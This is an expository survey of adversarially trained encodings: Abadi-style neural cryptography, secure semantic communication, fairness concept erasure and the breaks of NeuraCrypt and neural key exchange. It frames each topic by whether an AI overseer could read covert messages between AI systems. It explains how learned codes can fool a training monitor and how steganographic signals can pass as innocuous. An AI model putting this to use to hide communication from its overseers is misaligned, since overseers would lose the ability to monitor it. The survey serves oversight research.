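A message can even leak several bits while Eve's error stays at exactly half.

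### A code that leaks without lowering Eve's error

Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, built networks simple enough for a person to read the cipher they had learned. Their network turns each bit into an angle, where 0 is no turn and 1 is a half turn. Adding angles is then equivalent to XOR, because two half turns make a full turn, which is the same as no turn. If the network's weights are whole numbers, each ciphertext bit is the XOR of certain message bits and key bits. The researchers rounded the trained weights to whole numbers, checked that Bob could still decrypt, and read the cipher's formula from the rounded weights.

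With no Eve in the training, Alice and Bob learned to communicate in all 30 runs and never learned a secure cipher. One of the codes just swapped some message bits around and ignored the key. With an Eve that tried to reconstruct the message, as in Abadi and Andersen's method, they did begin to use the key. In one run with 8-bit messages they learned the following cipher, whose bits Coutinho and colleagues number from 0 to 7:

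| Ciphertext bit | Message bit | Key bits combined with it |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ | m₀ | k₃ |
| c₁ | m₃ | k₀ |
| c₂ | m₂ | k₀, k₃, k₄, k₅, k₆, k₇ |
| c₃ | m₁ | k₀ |
| c₄ | m₄ | k₁ |
| c₅ | m₅ | k₂ |
| c₆ | m₆ | k₂ |
| c₇ | m₇ | k₁ |

The key bit k₀ hides both m₃ and m₁. An eavesdropper who takes the XOR of c₁ and c₃ therefore cancels it:

c₁ ⊕ c₃ = (m₃ ⊕ k₀) ⊕ (m₁ ⊕ k₀) = m₃ ⊕ m₁

If c₁ and c₃ match, then m₁ and m₃ match too. Likewise, c₄ and c₇ reveal whether m₄ and m₇ match, and c₅ and c₆ reveal whether m₅ and m₆ match. Only five independent combinations of key bits protect the eight message bits, so the ciphertext leaks exactly three bits about the message.

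Learning that m₁ and m₃ are equal does not improve Eve's score. With random messages, the two bits are as likely to both be 0 as to both be 1. If Eve guesses 0 for both, it gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time, which averages one wrong bit out of two, the same as blind guessing. This is also true of the other pairs, so the best possible Eve still gets four of the eight bits wrong on average, and a larger network or longer training could not help. Because the loss for Alice and Bob depends on Eve's bit errors, training does not penalize them for reusing the key.

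Other ways of scoring Eve would expose the leak. By using the three relations, Eve can guess the entire message correctly one time in 32, compared with one in 256 for blind guessing. She would also do better if the messages were not random. If every message had a fixed marker that set m₁ to 0, then c₁ ⊕ c₃ would equal m₃. A monitor usually knows something about what the AI systems are likely to be discussing, so a test on random bits can make a code look safer than it would be in use.

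### A harder test for the code

Coutinho and colleagues concluded that Eve's task in the original method is too hard, which lets Alice and Bob succeed with a weak cipher. They replaced it with the chosen-message game from cryptography, in which Eve only has to identify which of two messages Alice encrypted. The key-reusing cipher does badly in this game. Seven times in eight, two random 8-bit messages differ in at least one of the three leaked relations, and an eavesdropper can then identify the right message with certainty. Guessing in the remaining cases brings its overall accuracy to 15 in 16, or about 94%.

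The change had a large effect on what the networks learned:

| Training | Runs per key size | Bob reads without error (4-, 8-, 16-bit keys) | One-time pad learned (4-, 8-, 16-bit keys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Eve | 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Eve reconstructs the message | 20 | 20, 18, 11 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Eve chooses between two messages | 20 | 19, 20, 20 | 19, 20, 19 |

Of the codes that worked for Bob, 4 of 49 were one-time pads under the original method, compared with 58 of 59 under the harder game. Every other eavesdropper would also fail against a one-time pad, but the researchers knew this from the formula rather than from Eve's failure. Under the original method, Eve would get half the bits wrong against either a one-time pad or the cipher that leaked three bits.

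The new version changed Eve as well as the game. Eve originally trained on two batches for each one that Alice and Bob received, and in the new version it trained on 20. Its new network was built from XOR operations, and the researchers enlarged it until it was good at breaking the kinds of ciphers that Alice and Bob tended to learn. They could do this because they understood those ciphers. For more complicated networks, whose codes nobody can write down, they describe designing a strong enough adversary as a hard open problem.

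### Eavesdroppers on learned radio codes

Engineers now use similar training to protect wireless links. In *semantic communication*, one neural network compresses an image or sentence into a short list of numbers, a transmitter sends them by radio, and another network recovers what the receiver needs. The receiver may need only the name of the object in a picture, not every pixel. The two networks train together, so their code is a learned communication channel, and anyone within range can intercept it.

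In some of these experiments, Eve doesn't learn during the contest. *Secure Semantic Communication via Paired Adversarial Residual Networks* (He, Wang and Quek, 2024) trained one module to add a small disturbance to the signal and another to remove it at Bob's end. The disturbance cut a fixed Eve's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits to about 40%, where chance is 10%. A similar disturbance worked almost as well when Alice trained against a substitute Eve with a different design, so the effect was not specific to one network. But neither version tested an Eve that had learned to read disturbed signals.

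*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Eve and the legitimate pair took turns to train, as in the 2016 experiments, on images of everyday objects and handwritten digits. Without protection, Eve recognised the images about as well as Bob once its reception was good. With protection, Bob's accuracy rose quickly while Eve's levelled off at a much lower value. Sagduyu and colleagues use Eve's accuracy as an empirical measure of leakage in place of a direct one, and they leave stronger eavesdroppers to future work.

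The system's design gives reason to doubt that this gap reflects missing information. Bob has no key, and he and Eve receive the same transmission through separate noisy channels. Their image-recognition networks also have the same design. If the two channels are equally noisy, an eavesdropper with a copy of Bob's network would do exactly as well as Bob, so any gap at equal noise must come from what Eve failed to learn. An overseer with access to Bob's parameters could read everything Bob reads.

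*Semantic Leakage and Privacy Preservation in Relay-Assisted Semantic Communications* (2026) reports a similar gap when the eavesdropper is the relay that passes the signal on. The relay and the destination were almost equally accurate before adversarial training, and repeated rounds of training made their accuracies diverge. If the destination receives only what the relay forwards and shares no key with the sender, it cannot have more information about the image than the relay received, so the relay's lower accuracy would again come from failing to use information it has.

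A key changes the argument because it gives Bob information that Eve lacks. In *Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation*, Kaaki, Slim and colleagues (2026) sent sentences from European Parliament debates using a key of 128 numbers. They measured how well Bob and Eve recovered the sentences with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words and word pairs in a reconstruction match the original. In an existing system that already trained against an eavesdropper, Bob scored 0.892 and Eve 0.233 on a fairly clear channel. Kaaki and colleagues added a second penalty, based on an InfoNCE estimate of how much Eve's received signal depends on the unencrypted content. Eve's score fell to 0.071, while Bob's fell only to 0.877.

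The paper does not claim that the system would withstand a larger eavesdropper or one retrained against the finished code. Its eavesdropper, Eve, was a small network with a fixed design. The score of 0.071 is also hard to interpret without a blind baseline, because a decoder that ignored the signal and always produced common words would score above zero.

Their own leakage estimates suggest that Eve received information that its score did not reflect. They tested the same trained system at three noise levels on a channel whose strength fluctuates. As the noise fell, Bob's score rose from 0.289 to 0.659 and the estimated leakage to Eve roughly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.68 nats (0.46 to 0.97 bits). Eve's BLEU score stayed between 0.072 and 0.074. More information seems to have been reaching Eve, but its decoder could not turn any of it into words. The leakage figures are InfoNCE estimates, which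 are only lower bounds, and Kaaki and colleagues say that they do not guarantee secrecy in either Shannon's sense or the cryptographic sense.

Sometimes a paper's own results show that an attacker was weak. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) tried to transmit whether a person in a photograph was smiling without revealing the person's sex. An attacker with the full list of protected numbers guessed the sex correctly 54.8% of the time, while another that saw only the system's prediction about the smile was right 57.4% of the time. The system computes that prediction from the protected numbers, so the first attacker could have computed it too and done at least as well. Eid and colleagues warn that a failed attacker "does not preclude a stronger one".

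### Stronger eavesdroppers and hidden images

Some researchers have concentrated on improving the eavesdropper. In *When Eavesdroppers Reason*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that transmitted photographs of faces without added protection. Their Eve had a copy of Alice's encoder but not Bob's decoder, and did not know exactly how the radio channel had distorted the signal. A conventional attack starts with a rough image, encodes it and adjusts the image until its encoding matches the intercepted signal more closely, but it often gets stuck. Tang and colleagues used language-model agents to direct the search. The agents judged whether a face was emerging, and could go back to an earlier attempt or start again. An image generator cleaned up promising results, which the agents then checked against the intercepted signal.

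When the noise was as strong as the signal, the conventional attacks recovered close to 0% of the faces well enough for a face-recognition system to match them to the originals, while the agents recovered 30% to 50%. With the signal about three times as strong as the noise, the agents recovered more than 75%. An image generator can produce a sharp picture of the wrong person, and it often did without the agents' repeated checks against the signal. The conventional attacks' near-zero score was very little indication of what a better reader could recover from the same transmission.

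Chi, He and colleagues (2025), in *DeepGuard*, tested eavesdropping and a defence against it with real radios instead of simulations. They point out that many earlier defences assume Eve has worse reception than Bob, which may not be true. Their defence alters the preamble, a standard sequence at the start of a transmission that receivers use to work out how the channel has distorted the signal. Bob knows the altered sequence and Eve does not, so it serves as a key. The defence reduced Eve's classification accuracy by up to 91% compared with Bob's. But they tested it on eavesdroppers that relied on the standard preamble. An Eve that worked out the distortion from the message itself, as the language-model agents did, might not need the preamble, although nobody has tried those agents against this defence.

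Eve can also fail without producing a bad reconstruction. In *Towards Secure Semantic Communications in the Presence of Intelligent Eavesdroppers*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first tested four kinds of attack on an unprotected system. Each recovered identifiable faces in over 80% of cases, and three did so in every case. They then trained a module that hides the signal for a private photograph inside the signal for an innocuous one. Bob runs the same module backwards to recover both pictures. Against this system, none of the attacks recovered an identifiable private face.

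The module needs no new key for each message, so Bob's network can extract the private picture from the signal alone. An eavesdropper who knew about the second picture and had enough examples of hidden pictures paired with their signals could try to train a substitute for that network. But Eve has little reason to try, because the best attack reconstructed the innocuous photograph quite faithfully. The researchers intended this, since a garbled image might have made an eavesdropper suspicious. A monitor in Eve's position would report that it had decoded the transmission and found a harmless picture.

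## Fresh attackers on data that a training adversary could not read

Research on fairness provides a direct test of whether one reader's failure predicts another's. An employer might want a neural network to assess job applications without considering the applicant's sex or race. Deleting those facts is not enough, because the wording often reveals them. Researchers train an *encoder*, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, against an adversary that tries to read the applicant's sex or race from the numbers. When the adversary does no better than chance, they may conclude that the numbers no longer contain this information. If they are right, a *fresh attacker* trained to read the finished encoder's output should also fail.

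No receiver in these experiments needs the attribute, and the encoder gains little or nothing by keeping it. If the attribute leaks anyway, a code whose receiver does need the hidden content is likely to leak more, since training would reward the sender for preserving that content. However, the fresh attackers learn from many thousands of labeled examples, which an overseer of AI systems will rarely have.

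### The same design, trained again

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave the first clear warning in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either whether the emojis removed from a tweet were happy or sad, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the author's race, gender and age. Each had two values, which were equally common in the data, so guessing would score 50%.

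As with Alice and Bob, the encoder's loss fell when the adversary did worse:

L_task − λL_adv

Here L_task measures errors on the main task, L_adv is the adversary's own loss, and λ sets how much the adversary's failure counts.

After 50 rounds of training on the emoji task, the adversary identified the author's race 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh attacker with the same design on the same tweets. It scored 56.0%. In a more realistic test, on 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the figure was 59.7%. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results:

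| Task | Hidden attribute | Fresh attacker, encoder trained without an adversary | Training adversary's distance from 50% | Fresh attacker, encoder trained against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 1.0 points | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 3.9 points | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 0.5 points | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 0.4 points | 57.3% |

The gender and age results are harder to interpret because the tweets came from only 436 people. If the same people wrote tweets in both the training and test sets, an attacker could beat chance by recognising how individuals write. The race data came from a much larger collection, but its labels were predicted partly from the words people used, which made race unusually easy to infer from the text.

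Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had removed the attribute from its training tweets but failed to remove it from new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute was still present even in the tweets the encoder was trained on.

Accuracy averaged 56.0%, but it also varied widely between messages. The researchers repeated the race experiment ten times and found 946 tweets, about a tenth of the test set, on which at least nine of the ten attackers agreed. The majority answer was correct for 776 of them, or 82%. These tweets tended to contain rarer words than those that split the attackers evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to lose their association with one group. A monitor that performs close to chance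 overall might therefore still read some messages fairly reliably, and agreement among several monitors could show which ones.

Making the training adversary stronger did not reliably lower the fresh attacker's score. The original adversary had 300 hidden units. For gender, an adversary with 8,000 units cut the attacker's score from 58.5% to 55.4%. For race on the emoji task, none of the larger adversaries improved on the original. For age, the attacker scored 60.2% against an adversary with 5,000 units, slightly more than with no adversary. Using five adversaries at once reduced the score to between 54.1% and 55.7%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its main task.

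The researchers also tried data in which race and mood were related, with one group writing 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. A fresh attacker scored 73.5% on a model trained without an adversary, 60.6% on one trained against the standard adversary, and between 63.8% and 69.4% on those trained against larger adversaries. The failure of a larger training adversary is therefore not necessarily better evidence that other attackers will fail.

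### Decoders of a different kind

Elazar and Goldberg used fresh attackers with the same design as the adversary, so they could not tell what a different kind of decoder would find. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tested this with GloVe, a set of vectors that represent English words. They tried to remove information about whether a word has male or female associations, as a first name can.

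Most of their decoders were kernel classifiers, which label a new vector by measuring its similarity to training examples with a formula called the *kernel*. A polynomial kernel, for example, computes (γx·y + α)^d for two vectors x and y, where x·y is the sum of the products of their matching entries and the researcher chooses γ, α and d. Changing the formula or one of these settings changes which combinations of a vector's entries the classifier can use.

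For each kernel, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier against an eraser that removed the pattern the classifier relied on. They then trained a network to convert the result back into ordinary word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel identified gender with over 99% accuracy. After erasure against a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings scored 59% on average, but a polynomial classifier with different settings scored 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the researchers had erased against, and erasing against a mixture of all the kernels gave no better protection.

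A classifier with a sigmoid kernel had also identified gender with over 99% accuracy from the original vectors. After erasure its accuracy was 49%, even when the eraser had targeted a different kernel, but the small neural network could still identify gender from the same vectors almost perfectly. A monitor's success on ordinary messages is therefore weak evidence that it can read messages altered to defeat a monitor, even a different kind of monitor.

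### What a guarantee against linear decoders covers

Some methods come with a proof that covers a whole class of decoders. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is one that Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It alters the vectors as little as possible, in the least-squares sense, so that their average is the same for every value of the attribute. If the attribute is sex, the average vector for men then equals the average vector for women. This makes the vectors useless to a linear decoder:

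1. For each vector x, the decoder computes a weighted sum of the entries, w·x + b. It then receives a penalty that depends on this sum and on the true attribute.
2. Suppose the penalty is *convex*, meaning that the penalty for the average of several sums is never greater than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy and squared error both have this property.
3. Replacing every man's sum with the men's average, and every woman's with the women's average, therefore cannot increase the average penalty.
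4. Because the two average vectors are equal, the two average sums are equal too. After the replacement, the decoder gives the same answer for everyone.
5. So for any linear decoder, there is a fixed answer that ignores the vectors and does at least as well.

Linear decoders judged by such a penalty can get no usable information about the erased attribute from the vectors. The proof holds however the decoder was trained and however much computing time it had. But it applies only to the attribute that the researchers chose to erase, and it is exact only for data in which the averages are equal. Averages from a sample will differ slightly from those of new data.

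The guarantee also does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex penalty, or nonlinear decoders. For example, when the secret is the XOR of a two-bit message, the average message is (½, ½) whether the secret is 0 or 1, so the message already meets LEACE's condition. Yet a linear cut-off gets the secret right 75% of the time, and a decoder that can also use the product of the bits always gets it right.

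In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to diagnose fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays and tried to remove the patient's sex from the networks' internal vectors. They scored decoders by AUROC, the probability that a decoder ranks a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, which is 0.5 for guessing. The strongest decoder scored 0.961 on the untreated vectors and 0.962 to 0.963 after LEACE.

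Parikh and colleagues also computed nonlinear features from the vectors and applied LEACE to those. Linear decoders then did little better than chance, but nonlinear ones scored between 0.831 and 0.905. These results come from an exploratory comparison with one training run per configuration, and the researchers warn against drawing general conclusions about the methods from them. The results are consistent with LEACE's proof, which doesn't cover nonlinear decoders. But a monitoring team that used only linear decoders would have wrongly concluded that almost no information about the patient's sex remained.

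### A decoder that did not learn to read

Even a fresh attacker of a suitable kind can fail because its training goes badly. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) developed a method to remove gender from vectors representing short professional biographies. They also tested a simplified version, a single encoder with four hidden layers. Fresh neural networks with two hidden layers predicted gender from its output no better than chance. A support vector machine, a kernel classifier that here relied mainly on nearby training examples, was right about 80% of the time.

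Akbari and colleagues then used another step of their method to reduce the number of entries in the vectors, and trained the networks again. This time the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. Processing a vector cannot add information about gender, so the information must already have been there when the networks first failed. The researchers conclude that those failures were mainly due to difficulty in training.

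That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. The extra step performs nonlinear calculations, so it did part of the decoding for the networks that read its output. The original networks may have been too small to do all of the decoding, however well they were trained. In either case, revealing the leak took a different kind of decoder or a different form of the data, not just a fresh attacker trained on the finished code.

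Akbari and colleagues therefore judged each erasure method by the most successful of ten attackers. The attackers were three neural networks with different random starting values and seven support vector machines with different settings. After the best of the earlier methods had been applied, the most successful attacker still identified gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the data.

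### Telling the causes apart

A training adversary's failure may not carry over to other readers because the code adapted to that adversary, because its kind of decoder was too limited, or because its training failed. Testers can investigate each possibility by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What the testers change | Who else might read the messages |
|---|---|---|
| The code adapted to the adversary | Freeze the code and train the same design from scratch | A similar reader with time to study the finished code |
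| The kind of decoder was too limited | Train decoders of other kinds | A reader that can perform the missing computation |
| The adversary's training failed | Keep the design, but vary its starting values, training settings or the form of its input | An identical reader with better training |

A network trained from scratch gets both new starting values and a code that no longer changes, so its success could come from either. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the adversary at intervals while the encoder was still learning, and this did not improve on their other methods. That suggests unlucky starting values were not the main problem on the tweets. A more direct test would be to freeze the encoder and keep training the original adversary. If it caught up with the fresh attackers, the changing code had been the problem. If it stayed at chance, it was probably stuck in a poor solution.

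If all the new decoders fail too, that is better evidence than a single failure, particularly if they work in different ways.

### How far removal can go

Adversarial training often reduces leakage. On the emoji task, it cut the fresh attacker's lead over chance from 14.5 percentage points to 6.0. For gender, the lead fell only from 10.1 points to 8.5. On the X-rays, standard adversarial training made very little difference. Decoders could still identify sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for networks trained without it. Some of the adversarially trained networks made similar diagnoses for men and women even though their internal vectors clearly revealed sex, so similar diagnoses were not evidence that the information about sex had been removed.

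Akbari and colleagues' full method, Obliviator, came much closer to complete removal. It works in rounds. In each round, an encoder reduces a statistical measure of dependence between the vectors and the attribute, and a second step makes the information needed for the main task easier to preserve in the next round. The measure covers a wide range of smooth nonlinear relationships, so the encoder does not have to train against one particular network. In theory, the measure is zero only when the vectors and the attribute are independent, but in practice the researchers must estimate it from a sample and use approximations to keep the calculation manageable.

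On biographies and two sets of tweets, Obliviator reduced the best of the ten attackers to about chance. Akbari and colleagues also tried a network with five hidden layers and several random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found no larger leak. By the end of the erasure, the network scored close to chance even on its own training examples. This is stronger evidence of erasure than failure on new examples, because a network can usually memorise examples that it cannot generalise from. But the researchers point out that a sufficiently flexible decoder could probably memorise any finite set of vectors, so this result also depends on the choice of decoder.

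Parikh and colleagues got a similar result when they tried Obliviator on the X-rays. The strongest decoder's AUROC for sex fell to between 0.500 and 0.514, but the AUROC for the diagnosis fell too, from 0.840 to about 0.75.

Another method passed the vectors through a noisy bottleneck. Decoders that tried to recover the patient's sex from one noisy vector per X-ray scored between 0.502 and 0.536. Decoders could recover it when they were given repeated outputs for the same X-ray, or the average output without the noise, so the method had not removed the information.

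For tables of personal records, Parikh and colleagues could calculate a limit that does not depend on any trained decoder. They used *fair normalizing flows*, networks whose operations can be reversed exactly. With a model of how common each combination of inputs is in two groups, this makes it possible to calculate how common each output is in each group. Half the total difference between these two sets of probabilities is the *total variation distance*, TV. If both groups are equally common, no decoder can identify the group correctly more often than

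(1 + TV)/2

because the best strategy is always to choose the group in which the observed output is more common.

For Dutch census records, this limited any decoder identifying a person's sex to about 51%. For US criminal records, where the attribute was race, the limit was 56% and a training adversary scored 52%, so a better decoder might have gained up to four points.

This protection can make the data less useful for other predictions. On the census records, removing information about sex reduced the AUROC for predicting whether someone had a high-level occupation from 0.90 to 0.71. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because sex and occupation were strongly related in the data.

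The ceiling is only as reliable as the model of the input data. Calculating it also requires the encoder's parameters, which an outside eavesdropper would not normally have. An overseer who controls the AI systems might have them, but would still need networks designed to make the calculation possible and a list of the facts that the systems' messages must not reveal.

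## Human codebreakers against encodings that learned attackers could not read

The attackers that recovered race and sex from supposedly cleaned data were ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples. A human codebreaker can also study how an encoding works and design an attack around regularities that its output must preserve. In two well-documented cases, researchers reported that neural networks had failed to break a scheme, and codebreakers broke it soon afterwards. Neither scheme was a learned communication channel in the full sense, because one used an encoder with random, untrained parameters, and in the other, two networks learned a shared key but no code for messages.

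### NeuraCrypt and the attackers that failed

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for hospitals to publish X-rays so that outsiders could train diagnostic models on them without seeing the pictures. The hospital creates a neural network with random parameters, keeps the parameters secret, and runs every X-ray through the network. The network cuts each image into 256 patches and turns each patch into 2,048 numbers. Before the last layer, it adds a vector that depends on the patch's position, and at the end it shuffles the patches into a new order for each image. Models trained on the encoded X-rays were about as accurate as those trained on the originals.

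Yala and colleagues proved that an ideal version of the scheme would be perfectly private, but nobody could build that version, and they acknowledged that the proof did not cover the real one. They therefore tested the real one with learned attackers. An attacker received the original X-rays, the encoded ones and the encoder's architecture, but was not told the encoder's parameters or which encoding belonged to which X-ray. It trained its own encoder to match the overall distribution of the real encodings as closely as possible.

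To score the attacker, the researchers encoded the same images with both networks and measured the attacker's squared error. They divided this by the error from guessing the average encoding for every image, so a score below 1 means the attacker has learned something.

| Encoder under attack | Attacker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Same design | 0.43 |
| NeuraCrypt, 2 layers | Same design | 7.97 |
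| NeuraCrypt, 7 layers | Same design | 4.44 |
| NeuraCrypt, 7 layers | Twice as wide | 4.53 |
| NeuraCrypt, 7 layers | Three times as wide | 4.57 |
| NeuraCrypt, 7 layers | Same design, trained on matched pairs | 0.25 |

The score was a poor measure of how hard the encoding was to break, since the attacker did worst against the two-layer version, which was presumably the easier target. The wider attackers did no better, but this is therefore only weak evidence that the attackers' size was not the problem. Yala and colleagues said that their tests did not prove privacy and that better algorithms might succeed. They also published a challenge for other researchers.

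### From a slight advantage to a complete break

Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved the first part of that challenge. They received 14,643 chest X-rays and the corresponding encodings in random order, and had to match them up. Random matching gets one right on average. They matched all of them in under six hours on a single machine, although they had essentially the same information as the learned attackers that had failed. They built the attack in stages:

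1. They generated many random encoders of the same design, which gave them as many labelled pairs of patches and encodings as they wanted. On these they trained two networks to judge whether a patch and an encoding belong together. The networks saw summary statistics, such as the mean, instead of raw pixels. They were right up to 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
2. To compare a whole image with a whole encoding, they searched for the pairing of patches with the best total score. Combining 256 weak judgements gave a test that was more than 95% accurate.
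3. They compared every image with every encoding and chose the best one-to-one matching. This got only about 2% of the images right. Even a test that is 99% accurate will wrongly accept about 100 of 10,000 candidates, and only one candidate is correct.
4. They undid the shuffling. The position vectors were the same for every image, so encoded patches from the same position resembled one another, and the team could line up all the images. One unknown ordering remained, common to the whole set. They found it using the poor matching from the previous step, because the errors in it were random and the correct matches all favoured the same ordering.
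5. With the patches in their proper places, they matched the images again and got about half right. Repeating the last two steps brought this to 100%.

The team could then train a copy of the secret encoder on the matched pairs. Each pair supplies about half a million known values, so they estimated that 60 pairs would determine all of the encoder's roughly 30 million parameters.

The analysts also used neural networks for part of this attack, so the choice of tool does not explain why the original attackers failed. The original attackers tried to find all the encoder's parameters at once by comparing overall distributions. The analysts used their networks to answer a much smaller question many times and combined the answers, which worked because the encoder treats patches separately and reuses the same position vectors. A tester who had stopped after the third stage would have reported that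 the attack failed on 98% of images. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a scheme as broken at the first sign of weakness, as cryptographers do.

NeuraCrypt's designers replied that the main part of their challenge remained unsolved. In that part, the attacker has the encodings and other X-rays of the same kind, but not the originals. Carlini and colleagues agree that their attack needs some originals, but they point out that a patient could supply one by asking for their own scan. They also describe a scheme that publishes every image unencrypted with a random tag attached, and prove that it would pass the unsolved part of the challenge, though the designers dispute this.

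An overseer could be in either position. If it logs the inputs of the AI systems as well as their messages, it has the originals and only needs to match them to the encodings. If it sees only the messages, the successful attack on NeuraCrypt is much weaker evidence that it could decode them.

### A key that an identical network could not learn

*Secure exchange of information by synchronization of neural networks* (Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter, 2001) described how two networks could agree on a secret key over a public line. Each network has three hidden units with whole-number weights between −L and L. In every round, both networks receive the same public random input. Each hidden unit produces +1 or −1, depending on the sign of its weighted sum, and the network sends only the product of the three over the line. Each network then adjusts its weights according to the other's product. After about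 400 rounds, the two networks' weights are exact opposites and can serve as a key.

Kanter and colleagues assumed that an eavesdropper, who hears all the inputs and announcements, would do best by running an identical network with the same learning rule. With 101 inputs per hidden unit, this took about 125 times as long as the partners needed. Even an eavesdropper that started with all but one of the 101 weights correct in each unit was likely to drift away from the correct weights. Kanter and colleagues had no mathematical proof of security, but they considered their simulations "clear evidence" of it.

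In 2002 Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir, in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*, explained why the identical network failed. They used an equivalent version of the scheme in which the partners adjust their weights only when their announcements agree, and end up with identical weights. Suppose for simplicity that each network has two hidden units, and that a unit gives the same output as its counterpart in the other network with probability p. The announcements agree if both pairs of units match, which has probability p², or if neither does, which has probability (1 − p)². When the partners adjust their weights, the chance that they make the same adjustment is therefore

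p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The eavesdropper has to adjust whenever the partners do, whether or not its own output agrees with theirs, so its chance of moving with them is only p. If p is 0.8, the partners move together 94% of the time, and the eavesdropper moves with them 80% of the time. Mismatched moves tend to push the weights apart, and beyond a closeness of about 0.8 they outweigh the eavesdropper's progress.

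The failure was therefore real and had a good explanation, but the explanation applied only to eavesdroppers that used that learning rule. Klimov and colleagues broke the scheme with three other methods.

The first attack used a genetic algorithm that simulated up to about 2,500 networks. The eavesdropper cannot see which hidden units the partners adjust, but only four combinations are possible. The algorithm therefore replaced each network with four copies, one for each combination, and later deleted the copies whose outputs differed from the partners'. In more than half the trials, at least one network found the key before the partners had fully agreed on it.

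The second method used the original kind of network and added one correction. When the attacker's output is wrong, the error usually comes from one hidden unit, most likely the one whose weighted sum is closest to zero. The attacker reverses that unit's output before adjusting the weights. With 100 random starting points, at least one attacker found the key before the partners did in over 90% of trials.

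The third method tracked the probability of every possible value of each weight instead of imitating the partners. In most cases, one value was close to certain by the time the partners finished. An attacker needs only the final weights, not the starting weights, which Kanter and colleagues had argued nobody could recover. The final weights are much easier to predict because the limits at −L and L gradually erase the effect of the starting values.

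The scheme's supporters later strengthened it. *Genetic attack on neural cryptography* (2005) reports that as L increases, the key exchange takes only polynomially longer, while the success of both the second attack and the genetic attack falls exponentially. A large enough L should therefore defeat both, but this evidence doesn't cover other attacks.

### What a trained eavesdropper and an overseer each have

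Codebreakers succeeded in these cases by changing the method of attack. An overseer can also do this, but it often lacks things that a trained eavesdropper gets automatically.

| Resource | Trained eavesdropper | Human or AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | The true message for every training example | Usually none, unless testers plant messages or can run the sender |
| Number of samples | As many as the experimenters generate | Whatever messages somebody logged |
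| Knowledge of the design | At most an architecture to copy | Possibly the systems' parameters and training records |
| Compute | Heavy training, then a small fixed calculation per message | Little for a person, but potentially a great deal for an AI |
| Context | Usually only the intercepted message | The task, and what the systems did before and afterwards |
| Freedom to change method | None beyond adjusting its parameters | Can redefine the problem and combine partial results |

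The eavesdropper is stronger in the first two rows. In Abadi and Andersen's experiment, a retrained Eve could learn from up to a billion messages labeled with the right answers. An overseer seldom has such labels, so it may not be able to tell a correct reading from a plausible wrong one. In the NeuraCrypt tests, the same attacker scored 4.44 without matched pairs and 0.25 with them, which shows how much labels can matter. If an eavesdropper fails despite having labels, an overseer with only a log of messages may well fail too.

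An overseer who can run the sender can close much of this gap. Carlini and colleagues had no labelled pairs from the secret encoder, so they made pairs with similar encoders. An overseer with a copy of the AI systems could give the actual sender chosen inputs and record the messages it sends. This is less reliable when the code depends on past exchanges that the copy has not processed.

### AI systems as codebreakers

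AI overseers can now do some of this analysis. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI models the source code of 191 ciphers and other cryptographic schemes, along with a program that checked their attacks. The models broke between 65% and 86% of a set of 49 schemes with known practical attacks. They may have remembered some of these attacks, but several models also recovered the secret of AIMer, a signature scheme in the set whose efficient attack appeared after their reported training cutoffs, in at least one version of the test.

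The other 142 schemes were much harder to break. Together, the models broke 14 of them at full strength, but ten of those attacks exploited programming errors and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only two revealed flaws in the design. One of these flaws was in the encryption scheme SpoC, where two models independently found that they could recover the entire 128-bit key with two queries.

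*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a version of AES reduced from ten rounds to seven. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*, the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and people mainly managed the project and checked calculations. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the US standards competition.

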